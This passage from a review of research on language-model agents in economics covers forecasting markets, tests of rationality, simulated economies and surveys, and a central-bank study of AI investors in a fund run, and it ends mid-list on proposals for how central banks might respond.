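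In five classic economic games, the language models beat the leading decision models on a measure of how typical each answer is, but matched the full range of human answers less well. The measure compares one answer from the model with one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is more common among people. Suppose 40% of people split a sum of money equally, 35% keep all of it and 25% give it all away. A model that always splits equally wins 60% of the comparisons, while a randomly chosen person would win 33% against another. The model therefore scores as more human than people do, although it never gives the answers that 60% of them choose.

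The third test used an experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between standard office hours and an alternative such as working from home. As the difference in pay changed, the applicants moved gradually from one option to the other, while the language models switched almost all at once. About 25% to 30% of the applicants seem to have chosen at random without paying attention, while nearly all the models of both kinds did so in fewer than 10% of cases.

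Decision models are thus better at reproducing a spread of answers, though the weaker ones did little better than an even spread. The study did not test them in a market, where each participant forecasts for 50 rounds. All three of its tests use single choices. If an agent draws a new answer from the same probabilities each round, its differences from the other agents do not last, which is also the weakness of copies run at a high temperature. The human data came out before the developers trained the models, so the models may be recalling published results here too, and the researchers call for tests on unpublished experiments.

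### What a sound comparison would include

The simplest protection against recall is to change the numbers. With a dividend of 3.3 and an interest rate of 4%, the asset in the pension-fund market would be worth 82.5. A model that still forecast 60, the value in the published experiment, would be recalling that value instead of calculating the new one. Moving the hidden ceiling and rewriting the story about pension funds would also help. But people have never played an altered or unpublished version, so researchers would have to pay for new human sessions, and the low cost of models is much of their appeal. Researchers who run new sessions could test the models before releasing the human results, so that no training text can contain them.

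Researchers should also choose the settings before they compare a model with people, or choose them in one experiment and keep them for the next. A memory of 3 and a temperature of 1 brought GPT-4 close to people in the Amsterdam markets. The resemblance would be much more convincing if the same settings also did so in a market that wasn't used to choose them. Researchers should publish the exact model version, memory, temperature, reasoning setting and full prompt with their results, since changing almost any of these has altered a result in at least one study. Chupilkin would add the trading rules to that list and have researchers vary them routinely.

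A sound comparison also needs several models, many runs of each and more human sessions than the six from the pension-fund market. It should cover the whole range of outcomes and forecasts as well as the averages.

Saxena and colleagues' study of the pension-fund market comes closest to this standard, but it kept the dividend and interest rate from the 2008 experiment, so the correct answer was the same as the published one.

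## What the experiments show about model rationality

Even a careful comparison with people needs a definition of rational behaviour, and researchers in this field use at least four. Henning and colleagues call a model rational if its agents price the share near its fundamental value. They also test whether the model's forecasts are unbiased, as rational expectations requires. Saxena and colleagues also consider whether an agent responds as well as it can to what the others in its market do. Both studies also compare the agents' earnings.

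If every trader is rational and knows that the others are too, the four standards agree. The share in the call market trades at 14, everyone forecasts 14, nobody gains by doing anything else, and earnings differ only because of luck with dividends. With other kinds of traders, the standards can conflict. In the single-model pension-fund markets, most o3 agents made unbiased forecasts during huge bubbles, but most GPT-4.1 agents made biased forecasts while the price stayed close to the asset's value.

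The six models in the call market show the same thing. The first four rows of the table are from markets where all the agents ran on one model, and the last row is from the market that mixed all six.

| Standard | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Price close to 14 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 or Grok-2, as the paper's figures conflict |
| Average error near zero, current round | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
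| Errors uncorrelated over time | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 |
| Errors uncorrelated with the forecast | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
| Earnings | Mistral Large | Grok-2 |

Five standards produce five different winners.

Buying a share for more than it is worth may still earn a trader more than holding cash. Suppose a share worth 14 trades at 20 and will sell for 24 in the next round. Buying it yields 24.7 on average, including the dividend, while keeping the 20 in cash yields only 21. Buying is therefore the best response, but it also pushes the price further above 14. Many agents in Ouyang and Sui's markets planned resales like this. In rounds when the price was above 14, their notes also contained slightly more about guessing when others would sell (a rise of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). Whether such a plan is rational depends on whether the agent sells before the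 price falls.

Earnings are also a poor measure of rationality because they depend on the quality of an agent's information. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) illustrates this. Three Claude Opus 4.8 agents bet against one another for 40 rounds, and those who had backed the right outcome split the pool in proportion to their stakes. One agent saw an exact clue to the outcome, while the other two saw it through sensors that misread it 10% and 25% of the time. In at least four of the five runs, the agent with the exact clue ended up with nearly all the money. The other two ran on the same model and would have lost even if they had judged their evidence perfectly. In a second market, two agents with identical information finished with unequal wealth, so luck mattered too.

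### Three tests of the same forecasts

Henning and colleagues tested each agent's forecasts separately and counted how many agents of each model passed. An agent passes if the data cannot rule out that it forecasts rationally.

The first test is whether an agent's forecast errors average zero. It covers forecasts for the current round and for two, five and ten rounds ahead. GPT-3.5 failed at all four horizons because its agents consistently forecast too high a price. GPT-4o did best for the current round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed about as often as people did, and less often at longer horizons.

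Matching people's results on this test means less than it seems to, because erratic forecasts make the test easier to pass. With 30 rounds of data, the test detects an agent's average error only if it exceeds about 0.37 times the standard deviation of that agent's errors. For current-round forecasts, the standard deviation of errors was 8.7 among people and 0.49 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If individuals varied as much as their groups did, a person with an average error of 3 would pass, while a Claude agent with an average error of 0.3 would fail.

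For the second test, the researchers regressed each agent's error on its error in the previous round. The slope should be zero for a rational forecaster, because someone whose low forecasts tend to be followed by more low forecasts could correct for this by aiming higher. GPT-3.5 had the largest share of agents that passed, despite having the worst forecasts. The regression includes a constant, which absorbs any steady part of the error. An agent that forecasts 2 too high every round, with some random variation, therefore has a slope of about zero, and the test does not detect its bias even though subtracting 2 from each forecast would remove it.

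Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the lowest pass rates on the same test, although at least half of its forecast errors for the current round were exactly zero. Forecasts and prices in this market are whole numbers. If the price moves from 14 to 15 and the agents take two rounds to follow, two consecutive errors of 1 are enough to create a correlation in a series of mostly zeros. The pattern may be real, but it would have cost the agents almost nothing.

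The third test is whether errors are related to the forecasts. Suppose the price is always 15 and an agent forecasts 14 or 16 at random. Its errors average zero and show no pattern over time, so it passes the other two tests. But it fails this one because its error can be predicted from its forecast, and it would do better to forecast 15 every time. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on this test at all four horizons, and most agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o failed.

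Stable prices make this test harder to pass. If the price barely moves, nearly all the variation in an agent's forecasts becomes forecast error. In GPT-4o's markets, the standard deviation was 0.87 for the price and 2.10 for forecasts ten rounds ahead. In Gemini 1.5 Pro's markets, the price ranged from 7 to 20, and short-term forecasts varied about as much as the price did. This probably explains why Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most rational forecaster on this measure, even though the researchers classified its prices as the least sensible.

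A rational forecaster's errors should average zero, be unrelated to its forecasts, and show no pattern over time. The regression that Saxena and colleagues used tests the first two conditions together, but it would miss a pattern over time.

### The best reply to a wrong forecast

None of these tests accounts for the other agents in the market. In the pension-fund market, the other agents matter more than anything else, because the price is the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. If five agents keep forecasting 300 and the sixth keeps forecasting 60, which is what the asset is worth, the average forecast is 260 and the price is about 250. The sixth agent is wrong by about 190 and earns nothing, because the payment falls to zero once the error reaches 7.

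The best steady forecast for the sixth agent is the one that turns out to be correct once it has been counted in the average. Calling it f:

f = ((5 × 300 + f) / 6 + 3) / 1.05

This gives f = 1,518 / 5.3, or about 286. The price then equals this forecast, so the sixth agent earns the maximum of 1,300 points every round. The other five agents' forecasts are still wrong by about 14, so they earn nothing. The sixth agent earns points only if its steady forecast is between about 278 and 295.

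More generally, if the others forecast F, the best steady reply is about 60 + 0.94(F − 60), which equals 60 only if F is 60. An agent that keeps answering 60 earns nothing once the others forecast about 69 or more. The textbook answer of 60 is therefore rational only if the others also give it or come very close.

The sixth agent replies well by moving from 60 to 286, but this raises the price from 250 to 286, further from the asset's value. Judged by the price, an agent that stayed at 60 would seem more rational, even though it would earn nothing.

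An agent can find this reply without understanding the others. If it starts at 60 and then repeats each price it sees, its forecasts go to 250, 281 and 285 and settle at 286. This works because the other five never change their forecasts. In a real bubble they do, and the next price depends on forecasts they have not yet submitted, so a good forecaster has to predict what the others will predict.

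### Two advanced models among trend followers

Saxena and colleagues ran this kind of test with real models. They put one advanced model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini, in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Markets made up only of Qwen3-14B agents had always formed bubbles. In markets made up only of their own copies, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had forecast 60 or very close to it.

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash both started at 60 and switched to trend following when the announced prices moved away from it. GPT-5 Mini first blended the fundamental value with the trend, then only extrapolated. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to write about how the other participants were forecasting, and it based its own forecast on what it estimated they would forecast next.

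| Sixth agent | Its earnings per round | Earnings of each Qwen3-14B agent | Rounds to peak | Rounds to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | | | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash earned 41% of the maximum, well above the Qwen3-14B agents around it. GPT-5 Mini earned 25%, less than the trend followers it had joined. The difference between the two advanced models is statistically clear.

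Gemini 3 Flash earned more than GPT-5 Mini but made the market less stable. With Gemini, bubbles rose a little faster and collapsed much faster than among six Qwen3-14B agents. With GPT-5 Mini, they took about two and a half rounds longer to build, which Saxena and colleagues describe as damping, although they also took slightly longer to deflate.

People have done the same as these two models. In an earlier experiment by Hommes and his co-authors, one participant forecast the fundamental value for four rounds and then switched to following the trend. The heuristic switching model describes this behaviour.

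Saxena and colleagues call the switch rational but conclude that the two models no longer fit rational expectations. A forecaster with rational expectations would have anticipated how the Qwen3-14B agents behaved, made almost no errors and earned close to 1,300.

That standard is probably too strict, since the Qwen3-14B agents ran at a temperature of 1 and nobody could have predicted the random part of their answers. If each of the five agents varied by 30 around its expected forecast, which is not much when prices are in the hundreds, the price would vary by about 11. Even the best possible forecaster would then earn nothing in many rounds. The study compares the models' earnings with the maximum payment rather than the most anyone could have earned, so it can't show how far they fell short of what was achievable.

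Sensible models sometimes go along with bubbles in the call market, too. In Ouyang and Sui's two-model markets, overpricing was far smaller when GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek V3 each made up half of the traders than when GPT-4o Mini traded alone. But in some other pairings, the price was as wrong as when the more bubble-prone model traded alone. Ouyang and Sui suggest that the speculators drew the other half of the traders into the bubble.

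### Steps of reasoning

Economists often use a game called the beauty contest to study how far people think ahead. In a common version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random picks, averaging 50, chooses 33. One who expects everybody else to choose 33 chooses 22, and so on down to 0, the only right choice if all players are fully rational. The number of steps in a player's reasoning is called her level.

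Reasoning about others' forecasts works similarly in the pension-fund market, but in much smaller steps. If the others forecast 300, the best steady reply is 286. If they all reason that way and forecast 286, the best steady reply is 274. Each step closes about 6% of the remaining gap to 60, so twelve steps only halve it. An agent that immediately forecasts 60 is betting that everyone else will also reason all the way to 60.

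*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that larger models start at lower numbers in the beauty contest, closer to the equilibrium, but that each agent keeps the same level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. The paper attributes the regular patterns of human play to levels that change during a game. An agent with a fixed level would have kept forecasting 60 among the Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini did not, so either the finding does not extend to these models or it does not extend to markets that pay for accuracy every round.

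People also adjust to their opponents. In a 2025 study by Barak and Costa-Gomes, participants in a beauty contest game chose lower numbers against language models than against other people.

### Recognising a problem and solving it

When a model prices a share at 14 or an asset at 60, it may have worked out the price by reasoning or recognised a familiar exercise, and both explanations have serious defenders.

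Models may answer famous problems correctly because they recognize them, since the correct answers appear throughout the training text. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that people depart from the textbook answer because they cannot do the full calculation and use shortcuts, whereas a model recombines solutions it has read and so never makes the human mistakes. If this is right, models should look rational in well-known games and make errors unlike human ones in new games.

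The strongest evidence that models rely on recognizing familiar games, rather than working out an equilibrium, comes from games without names. Models do well on classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) removed the names and stories, leaving only a table of random payoffs for each combination of choices. The success rate was 34% with two choices per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut the rate for the smallest games to 10%, which suggests that the models imitated the form of the examples.

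Teo's own survey of earlier studies fits the theory less well. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the textbook solution is to refuse to cooperate, because each player does better that way whatever the other does. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. It also shared money more equally than people do in a game where the selfish answer is to keep everything. If models retrieved textbook solutions, they should have been closer to these answers than people were. The theory fits stronger models better. In one of the surveyed studies, agents with better reasoning moved towards the theoretical solution of a bargaining game and away from the human results.

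*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) can be cited as evidence that models reason generally rather than repeat textbook answers. It describes tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which researchers varied how likely each match was to end, added a player that moved at random and, in one run, let the mix of players mutate. These changes made the winning strategy hard to know in advance. The models were competitive in every version, and each had its own style. But the repeated prisoner's dilemma is among the most written-about games, and a model that had only read about reliable strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, could do fairly well under many conditions.

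Training experiments avoid some of that problem. In *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on economics problems, and it then reached equilibrium more often in games that were not part of the training. Its play did not improve in nim, a game of removing objects from piles that has a known winning formula. The researchers conclude that the model had learned general principles of strategy, but it could have read about the games before this training.

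The matrix-game study supports the same conclusion. After further training on matrix games, models gave consistent answers when the researchers reordered the choices or added a constant to every payoff, as a real solution method would. They also handled games of other sizes, but performance collapsed at about twelve choices per player. Models can therefore learn a method as well as a set of answers, though a method learned on one kind of game may not carry over to a market.

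Gemini 3 Flash's switch among the trend followers is the best evidence of reasoning from the markets themselves, because a model that had only memorised the solution would have kept forecasting 60. But its advantage came partly from knowledge, since it sometimes cited the price equation, which the Qwen3-14B agents apparently did not know. Saxena and colleagues compare this to a trader drawing on experience, because the model used what it knew about the market's structure without assuming that a bubble would form. Every agent read in its instructions that higher forecasts raise demand, so the equation added only the exact size of the effect. GPT-5 Mini recognised the experiment when asked, but earned much less than Gemini 3 Flash.

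A market of identical agents can't show whether an agent remembered the answer, calculated the value or chose the best reply, because all three give 60. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same weakness in many classic games, where players who reason to different depths make the same choice. It presents new and adapted games in which each depth, up to ten steps, leads to a different action.

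Researchers could adapt the pension-fund market in this way by telling a model before the first round that five programmed agents will always forecast 300, then asking it for one forecast that it must keep. A model that gave the textbook answer would forecast 60, one that copied the others would forecast 300, and one that worked out the best reply would forecast about 286. Researchers could change the 300 to create as many versions as they liked, each with a different right answer.

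## Whether simulated economies of language-model agents can inform policy

A central bank can't test a new way of setting interest rates on the whole country before adopting it. It could test it cheaply and repeatedly on a simulated population of language-model agents, but the results are useful only if the agents respond to the policy as people would. A financial supervisor might run a similar simulation to predict how markets will behave once AI systems do much of the trading. It matters much less in that case whether the agents resemble people, because the traders being studied are AI systems. Evidence that models forecast differently from people therefore weakens the case for using them as stand-ins for the public, but has little bearing on their use in predicting how AI traders will behave.

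### Interest-rate rules in the laboratory

Economists already use human forecasting experiments to study monetary policy. Participants forecast inflation and the output gap, which is how far production is above or below its normal level. A computer calculates the actual values from the average forecasts and the central bank's interest rate. Researchers run the same economy under different interest-rate rules.

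The rule matters because borrowers care about the real interest rate, meaning the interest rate minus the inflation they expect. Suppose inflation and expected inflation both rise from 2% to 4%. If the central bank raises its rate by half a point for every extra point of inflation, the rate goes up by 1 point and the real rate falls by 1. Cheaper borrowing leads people to spend more, which raises inflation further, so the high forecasts help cause high inflation. If the bank instead raises its rate by 1.5 points for every extra point, the rate goes up by 3 points and the real rate rises by 1. Spending falls, which brings inflation back down.

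Cars Hommes's 2021 survey of this research, *Behavioral and Experimental Macroeconomics and Policy Analysis*, reports that groups of people behave broadly as this reasoning suggests. Their expectations become steadier when the interest rate changes by more than inflation does, though prices can take a long time to settle.

Simulations with model agents would support the same advice to a central bank as experiments with people only if the agents forecast roughly as people do, and the advice could depend on which model the bank chose. If every agent worked out the inflation target and forecast it from the first round, much as Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 in every round of the pension-fund market, inflation would stay at the target under either rule, apart from chance shocks. The experiment would then wrongly suggest that the choice of rule makes no difference. With agents that extrapolate as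 strongly as Qwen3-14B, inflation could instead run away under a rule that steadies it in human groups.

### Whole economies of agents

More ambitious simulations model an economy instead of a single laboratory market. In EconAgent, which Nian Li and colleagues published in 2024, household agents decide only how willing they are to work and what share of their money to spend. The economy also includes a government and a bank, but no agent runs a firm.

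Feng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimCity*, built a much fuller version with up to 1,000 households, most of whose reasoning ran on GPT-4o Mini. Households choose what to buy, whether to take or leave a job, where to live, and how much to save, borrow or invest. Firms set prices, wages and output, and a government taxes and spends. New households arrive over the first three simulated years, and the population then stays fixed for twelve more. Once a year the central bank sets its interest rate by a formula:

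interest rate = natural rate + target inflation + α × (inflation − target inflation) + β × (output − trend output)

The rate cannot go below zero, and the bank moves towards it gradually. An α above 1 is the more-than-one-for-one response from the human experiments, so SimCity could be used to test that rule on model agents. Feng and colleagues report two shocks, one to the prices of goods and one to the skills that firms need.

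To validate the simulation, they checked which well-known regularities of real economies it reproduced. They ran the same check on EconAgent and on two older simulations, from 2011 and 2013, whose agents follow fixed rules.

| Regularity | What it says | Two rule-based simulations | EconAgent | SimCity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips curve | Inflation is lower when unemployment is high | Neither | Yes | Yes |
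| Okun's law | Output grows more slowly when unemployment rises | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Beveridge curve | There are fewer vacancies when unemployment is high | One of the two | No data | Yes |
| Engel's law | Poorer households spend a larger share of income on food | No data | No data | Yes |
| Law of demand | People buy less of a good when its price rises | No data | No data | Yes |
| Volatile investment | Investment swings more than consumption | No data | No data | Yes |

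Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote that EconAgent reproduced Okun's law but not the Phillips curve. That claim appears to be wrong, or at least to rest on a stricter test, because Feng and colleagues credit EconAgent with both, and they had no reason to overstate the results of a simulation they were trying to improve on.

Some of these successes come more from how SimCity is built than from its agents. Every household must spend a minimum amount on essentials. If the minimum is 500, it takes half of an income of 1,000 and a tenth of an income of 5,000, so the share spent on food would fall with income even if rich and poor agents split the rest of their money identically. Output depends on labour through a fixed formula, so it tends to fall when more people are out of work, and the rule-based simulations reproduced Okun's law without any language model. The Phillips curve is better evidence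 that the agents contribute something, since both rule-based simulations failed to reproduce it.

The responses to shocks have the same weakness. Feng and colleagues simulated automation by rewriting firms' requirements so that IT skills replaced physical labour. Workers with IT skills then earned increasingly more than workers without them, which is close to what the researchers had put in. When they raised or cut the prices of 7 of the 44 goods by half, prices drifted back to their old levels over the following years, a sensible result but not a new one for a policymaker. They had to add checks against absurd decisions, such as a price change of several orders of magnitude. They write that they have not calibrated SimCity to real data and that it does not predict reality.

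*AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that turns an economist's hunch into a simulation. The system first searches more than 13,000 economics papers and proposes a hypothesis. It then translates the hypothesis into settings for a simulated economy of households, firms, a government and a bank, and finally runs the simulation and reports the results. The user can step in at every stage.

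The evaluation of AgentEconomist focused on the system's hypotheses and left its simulated economy largely untested. Fifteen people with backgrounds in economics and related fields compared the hypotheses with those of leading chatbots, mainly GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a five-point scale, AgentEconomist scored 4.50 for grounding in the literature, against 3.11 for the chatbots, and 4.05 for novelty, against 3.12.

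Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who asked whether government support for innovation makes households spend more. In the simulation, switching the support on raised income by 27.9%, wealth by 21.7% and consumption by 4.3%. They describe the direction of these results as consistent with economic theory and do not claim a discovery. The directions are as expected, but a finance minister would want to know the sizes of the effects, which the validation does not test. The typical workflow whose cost they estimate had only five households and took about 20 minutes.

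### Simulated surveys

A simulated survey is a simpler task for the agents, since each one only has to answer as a particular person would. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024) recreated the quarterly American survey that Bybee had used as a benchmark. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes the names of most participants, so the researchers could look up their education, jobs and employers. They gave GPT-4o Mini these profiles one at a time, along with the median forecasts from past surveys and the economic data available at each survey date, and asked it to forecast more than 20 economic series from 1999 to 2023.

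The model's forecasts of economic output and unemployment were more accurate than those of professional forecasters in 63% to 81% of surveys, depending on the series and the horizon. Its advantage was smaller for other series. Its year-ahead forecasts of the interest rate on three-month government debt were off by 1.15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.21 for the professional forecasters.

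Much of this skill came from the professionals themselves. Removing the personal profiles raised the error for output by 4% to 15%, and removing both the profiles and the economic data raised it by 8% to 37%. Removing the past human forecasts as well raised it by 53% for forecasts a year ahead and made it more than seven times as large for the current quarter. Hansen and colleagues conclude that models should supplement human forecasters, not replace them. If the real survey stopped, the simulated one would lose its best source of information.

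Hindsight may explain some of the rest. To check for it, Hansen and colleagues asked the model to recall the true values, and its errors for output were 38 times as large as when it forecast the current quarter. But a model that cannot recall exact figures may still have learned the general course of events. While interest rates were stuck near zero after the 2008 financial crisis, the professionals kept forecasting that they would rise within a year, whereas GPT-4o Mini's forecasts stayed near zero until the Federal Reserve began raising rates in 2015. Having read about the period could produce such forecasts, but so could simply repeating the last value. In 2024, which the model's training text did not cover, the median professional often did better than the median agent, though four quarters are too few to settle whether hindsight helped the model.

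The interest-rate example also shows why accuracy is the wrong goal for a stand-in for human forecasters. A central bank surveys forecasters to learn what they expect, including their mistakes. In those years it would have learned that professionals expected higher rates, which matters because such expectations affect current borrowing and lending. The simulated survey would have missed this because its forecasts were correct.

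*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025), from the Bank of England, simulated households using a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 whose training text ended in September 2021, before British inflation surged. Each prompt described a respondent to the Bank's survey by age, income, housing, social class, education and region, and gave recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. The model then chose from the survey's answer options. The table compares average answers for February 2023, when the official inflation rate was 9.2%.

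| Question | People | GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | GPT-3.5, temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year | 8.6% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Inflation in one year | 5.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Inflation in two years | 3.8% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in five years | 3.9% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

A temperature of 1.5 had fitted an earlier round of the survey best, and it also gave the better match for current inflation here. The long-term answers are a bigger problem, because central banks watch them to see whether the public still trusts the inflation target. If the Bank of England had relied on the simulation, it would have thought that households expected 5.4% inflation in five years' time, not 3.9%, and might have raised interest rates more than necessary.

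GPT-3.5 overreacted to food prices, as people do, but more strongly. When inflation in food and restaurant prices was one point higher, its estimate of overall inflation rose by 0.68 points, although these items make up only 17% of household spending. A regression on two decades of the human survey gives about 0.3 points. The model also overreacted to energy prices, while its response to all other prices was about right. Together, these responses imply that a one-point rise in the inflation rate of every item would raise its estimate by 1.6 points instead of 1. Anesti and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 lacks a consistent model of how inflation works.

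The correlation between a person's answer and GPT-3.5's answer when playing that person was never above 0.07. The model reproduced some differences between groups, particularly by income and type of housing, but it missed the largest one in the survey. Other things being equal, people aged 55 to 64 put current inflation about 5 percentage points higher than those aged 16 to 24, perhaps because the older group remembered earlier inflation. At a temperature of 0, GPT-3.5's answers for the two groups differed by less than half a point, and in the opposite direction.

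Updating the model can also change the results. When Anesti and colleagues left the inflation figures out of the prompt, OpenAI models' estimates rose by about 3 percentage points for each later year of release, even among some models that supposedly had the same training cutoff. The researchers suspect that later rounds of training on user feedback exposed the models to news of the inflation surge. A central bank that ran such a survey every quarter on the latest model could mistake the effect of a model update for a change in public opinion.

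### When the policy itself is new

Even a simulation that matched every known pattern might fail to predict the effects of a new policy, which is what policymakers care about most. Robert Lucas explained why in 1976, in an argument now called the Lucas critique. Relationships in past data depend partly on what people expected of the policy at the time, so a new policy can change the relationships themselves. The Phillips curve is the standard example. A government that sees low unemployment alongside high inflation in past data may try to raise employment by allowing more inflation, but once workers expect the inflation, they ask for higher wages and the extra jobs disappear.

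Suppose one simulated economy contains agents who expect last year's inflation to continue, and another contains agents who expect the central bank to hit its target. While the target is 2% and inflation stays near it, both kinds of agent forecast about 2%, so both simulations match the historical record equally well. If the bank raises its target to 4%, the agents who trust the target revise their forecasts at once, while the others lag by a year or more. The bank therefore cannot use that record to determine which simulation better predicts the effects of raising the target.

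Advocates of language-model agents think they can avoid this problem. Traditional simulations give agents fixed rules that cannot take a new policy into account, whereas a language model can read a description of a policy, such as a universal basic income, and decide how to respond. Chen and colleagues make this case for the economy inside AgentEconomist. But an agent that responds flexibly may still respond differently from people, and a model trained on economics textbooks may reproduce the Phillips curve because it learned the curve from them.

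A more demanding test is whether agents change their behaviour as people do when the rules change. The results so far are mixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed trends under positive feedback and stopped under negative feedback, as people did. In the demand experiment of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 reacted more strongly to surprises when they lasted, but it adjusted a little over half as much as people did. Researchers would learn more about agents' use for policy by testing them on changes like these, which can also be measured in people, than by adding to a list of regularities.

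In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed social simulations built on language models and found that many researchers had validated theirs only by judging whether the agents seemed believable. They argued that even the most careful validation did not show that a simulation was fit for its purpose. They added that language models may make the old problems of simulation worse, because it is hard to trace why an agent acted as it did. SimCity does better than the weakest studies they describe, since its developers compared it with known regularities, but none of those comparisons concerned a policy.

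Defenders reply that the alternatives are poor too. Most policy models assume rational expectations, but Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, despite its faults, described people in the pension-fund market better than any rational benchmark. Statistical models of people also have faults. In the Bank of England's data, the estimated effect of the prices of goods other than food and energy on perceived inflation ranges from 0.11 to 0.67, depending on which years the regression covers.

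The reply is fair as far as rational expectations go, but a stand-in for respondents should also predict better than simple statistics, and GPT-3.5 did not. A regression on the respondents' age, income and other personal details explains about 11% of the variation in their perceptions of current inflation, a correlation of about 0.33. With the same details, GPT-3.5 reached a correlation of only 0.03 at a temperature of 0. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to the respondents' answers. Even so, a bank that already has survey data would do better to fit a regression than to use GPT-3.5 to predict the perceptions of individual households.

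### A run on an investment fund

Supervisors who want to know how AI investors will behave can set most of these objections aside, because they do not need a human benchmark. They must still test the models, instructions and settings that investors use, and repeat the tests when any of these change.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, examines a run on an investment fund, in which investors withdraw their money because they fear that others will. Its stated aim is to learn how AI agents decide, not to predict what people would do.

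The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose whether to redeem their share now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. The fund must sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so every unit paid out costs it 1.25 units of assets, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors redeem, staying pays:

payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W)

θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 do. An investor should therefore stay if she expects the others to stay and leave if she expects most of them to leave. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 staying is. In between, theory allows either everyone or nobody to redeem.

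Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places with two types of AI. One was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The other was Q-learning, a simpler method already common in automated trading. A Q-learning program has no information about the fund. It repeatedly tries both actions, keeps a running estimate of what each one pays, and increasingly picks the one with the higher estimate.

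| Version of the game | DeepSeek-R1 | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | Some redeem and some stay in the middle range | All redeem when θ is below about 0.56, all stay above it |
| The fund may default and pay nothing | Almost no change | Most redeem even when staying is clearly better |
| Each investor sees θ with a small error | Close to the theoretical prediction | Too many redeem when the errors are larger |

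In the version with default risk, the fund pays 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so the change should not affect a risk-neutral investor. It did affect the Q-learning programs, because of what economists call the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. If θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average when nobody redeems. Each default cuts the program's estimate of the payoff from staying by a tenth, so five in a row would lower it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. Such a streak happens about once in 3,000 attempts, and the programs trained for 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate falls below 1, the program rarely stays again, so the estimate is rarely corrected.

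DeepSeek-R1 calculated the average payoffs correctly and ignored default risk, but its agents had trouble predicting one another. With θ at 0.55, 30 copies with identical prompts and a temperature of zero formed different expectations of the others. Those that expected the others to settle on the outcome best for everybody stayed, while those that assumed the others would choose at random, or that prepared for the worst, redeemed. Each line of reasoning made sense, but nobody could have predicted how many investors would leave.

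When the agents instead received slightly different private signals about θ, they all assumed that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and their decisions matched the theory. Anand and colleagues take the earlier disagreement as evidence that the model reasons and does not just retrieve known solutions. The result with private signals is weaker evidence of this, because economists have a standard solution for such games, some agents recognised the type of game in their reasoning, and all of them used the standard method.

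The prompt's wording also affected the model. When the researchers described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund, fewer agents redeemed. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the model cautious about money. If so, an adviser's choice of words could make a run on a real fund more or less likely.

The working paper recommends that supervisors collect data on which types of AI investors use, because stress tests that ignore the differences will miss risks. It also recommends that trading halts and similar safeguards work whatever type of AI is trading, and that investors who delegate decisions to AI learn its limits. The call for data is well founded, but the type of AI is probably too coarse a category. In the pension-fund market, the reasoning setting and the mix of models also affected whether bubbles formed, so supervisors would need data on those too.

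### Central banks and traders they may not understand

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier made bold proposals in August 2026 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual Jackson Hole symposium for central bankers. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, starts from what he calls asymmetric understanding. He argues that AI agents will learn how people think while people remain unable to interpret how the agents decide. In ordinary markets, one trader may know facts that another does not, but both describe the world in the same terms.

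Monetary policy would then become a lopsided game. A central bank relies on markets to pass its decisions on to borrowers, and it has to anticipate how traders will respond. If AI traders can predict the bank better than the bank can predict them, they could profit from its moves or even engineer a crisis that forces a rescue. Brunnermeier suggests four shifts in response:

- simple, blunt rules in place of finely tuned decisions
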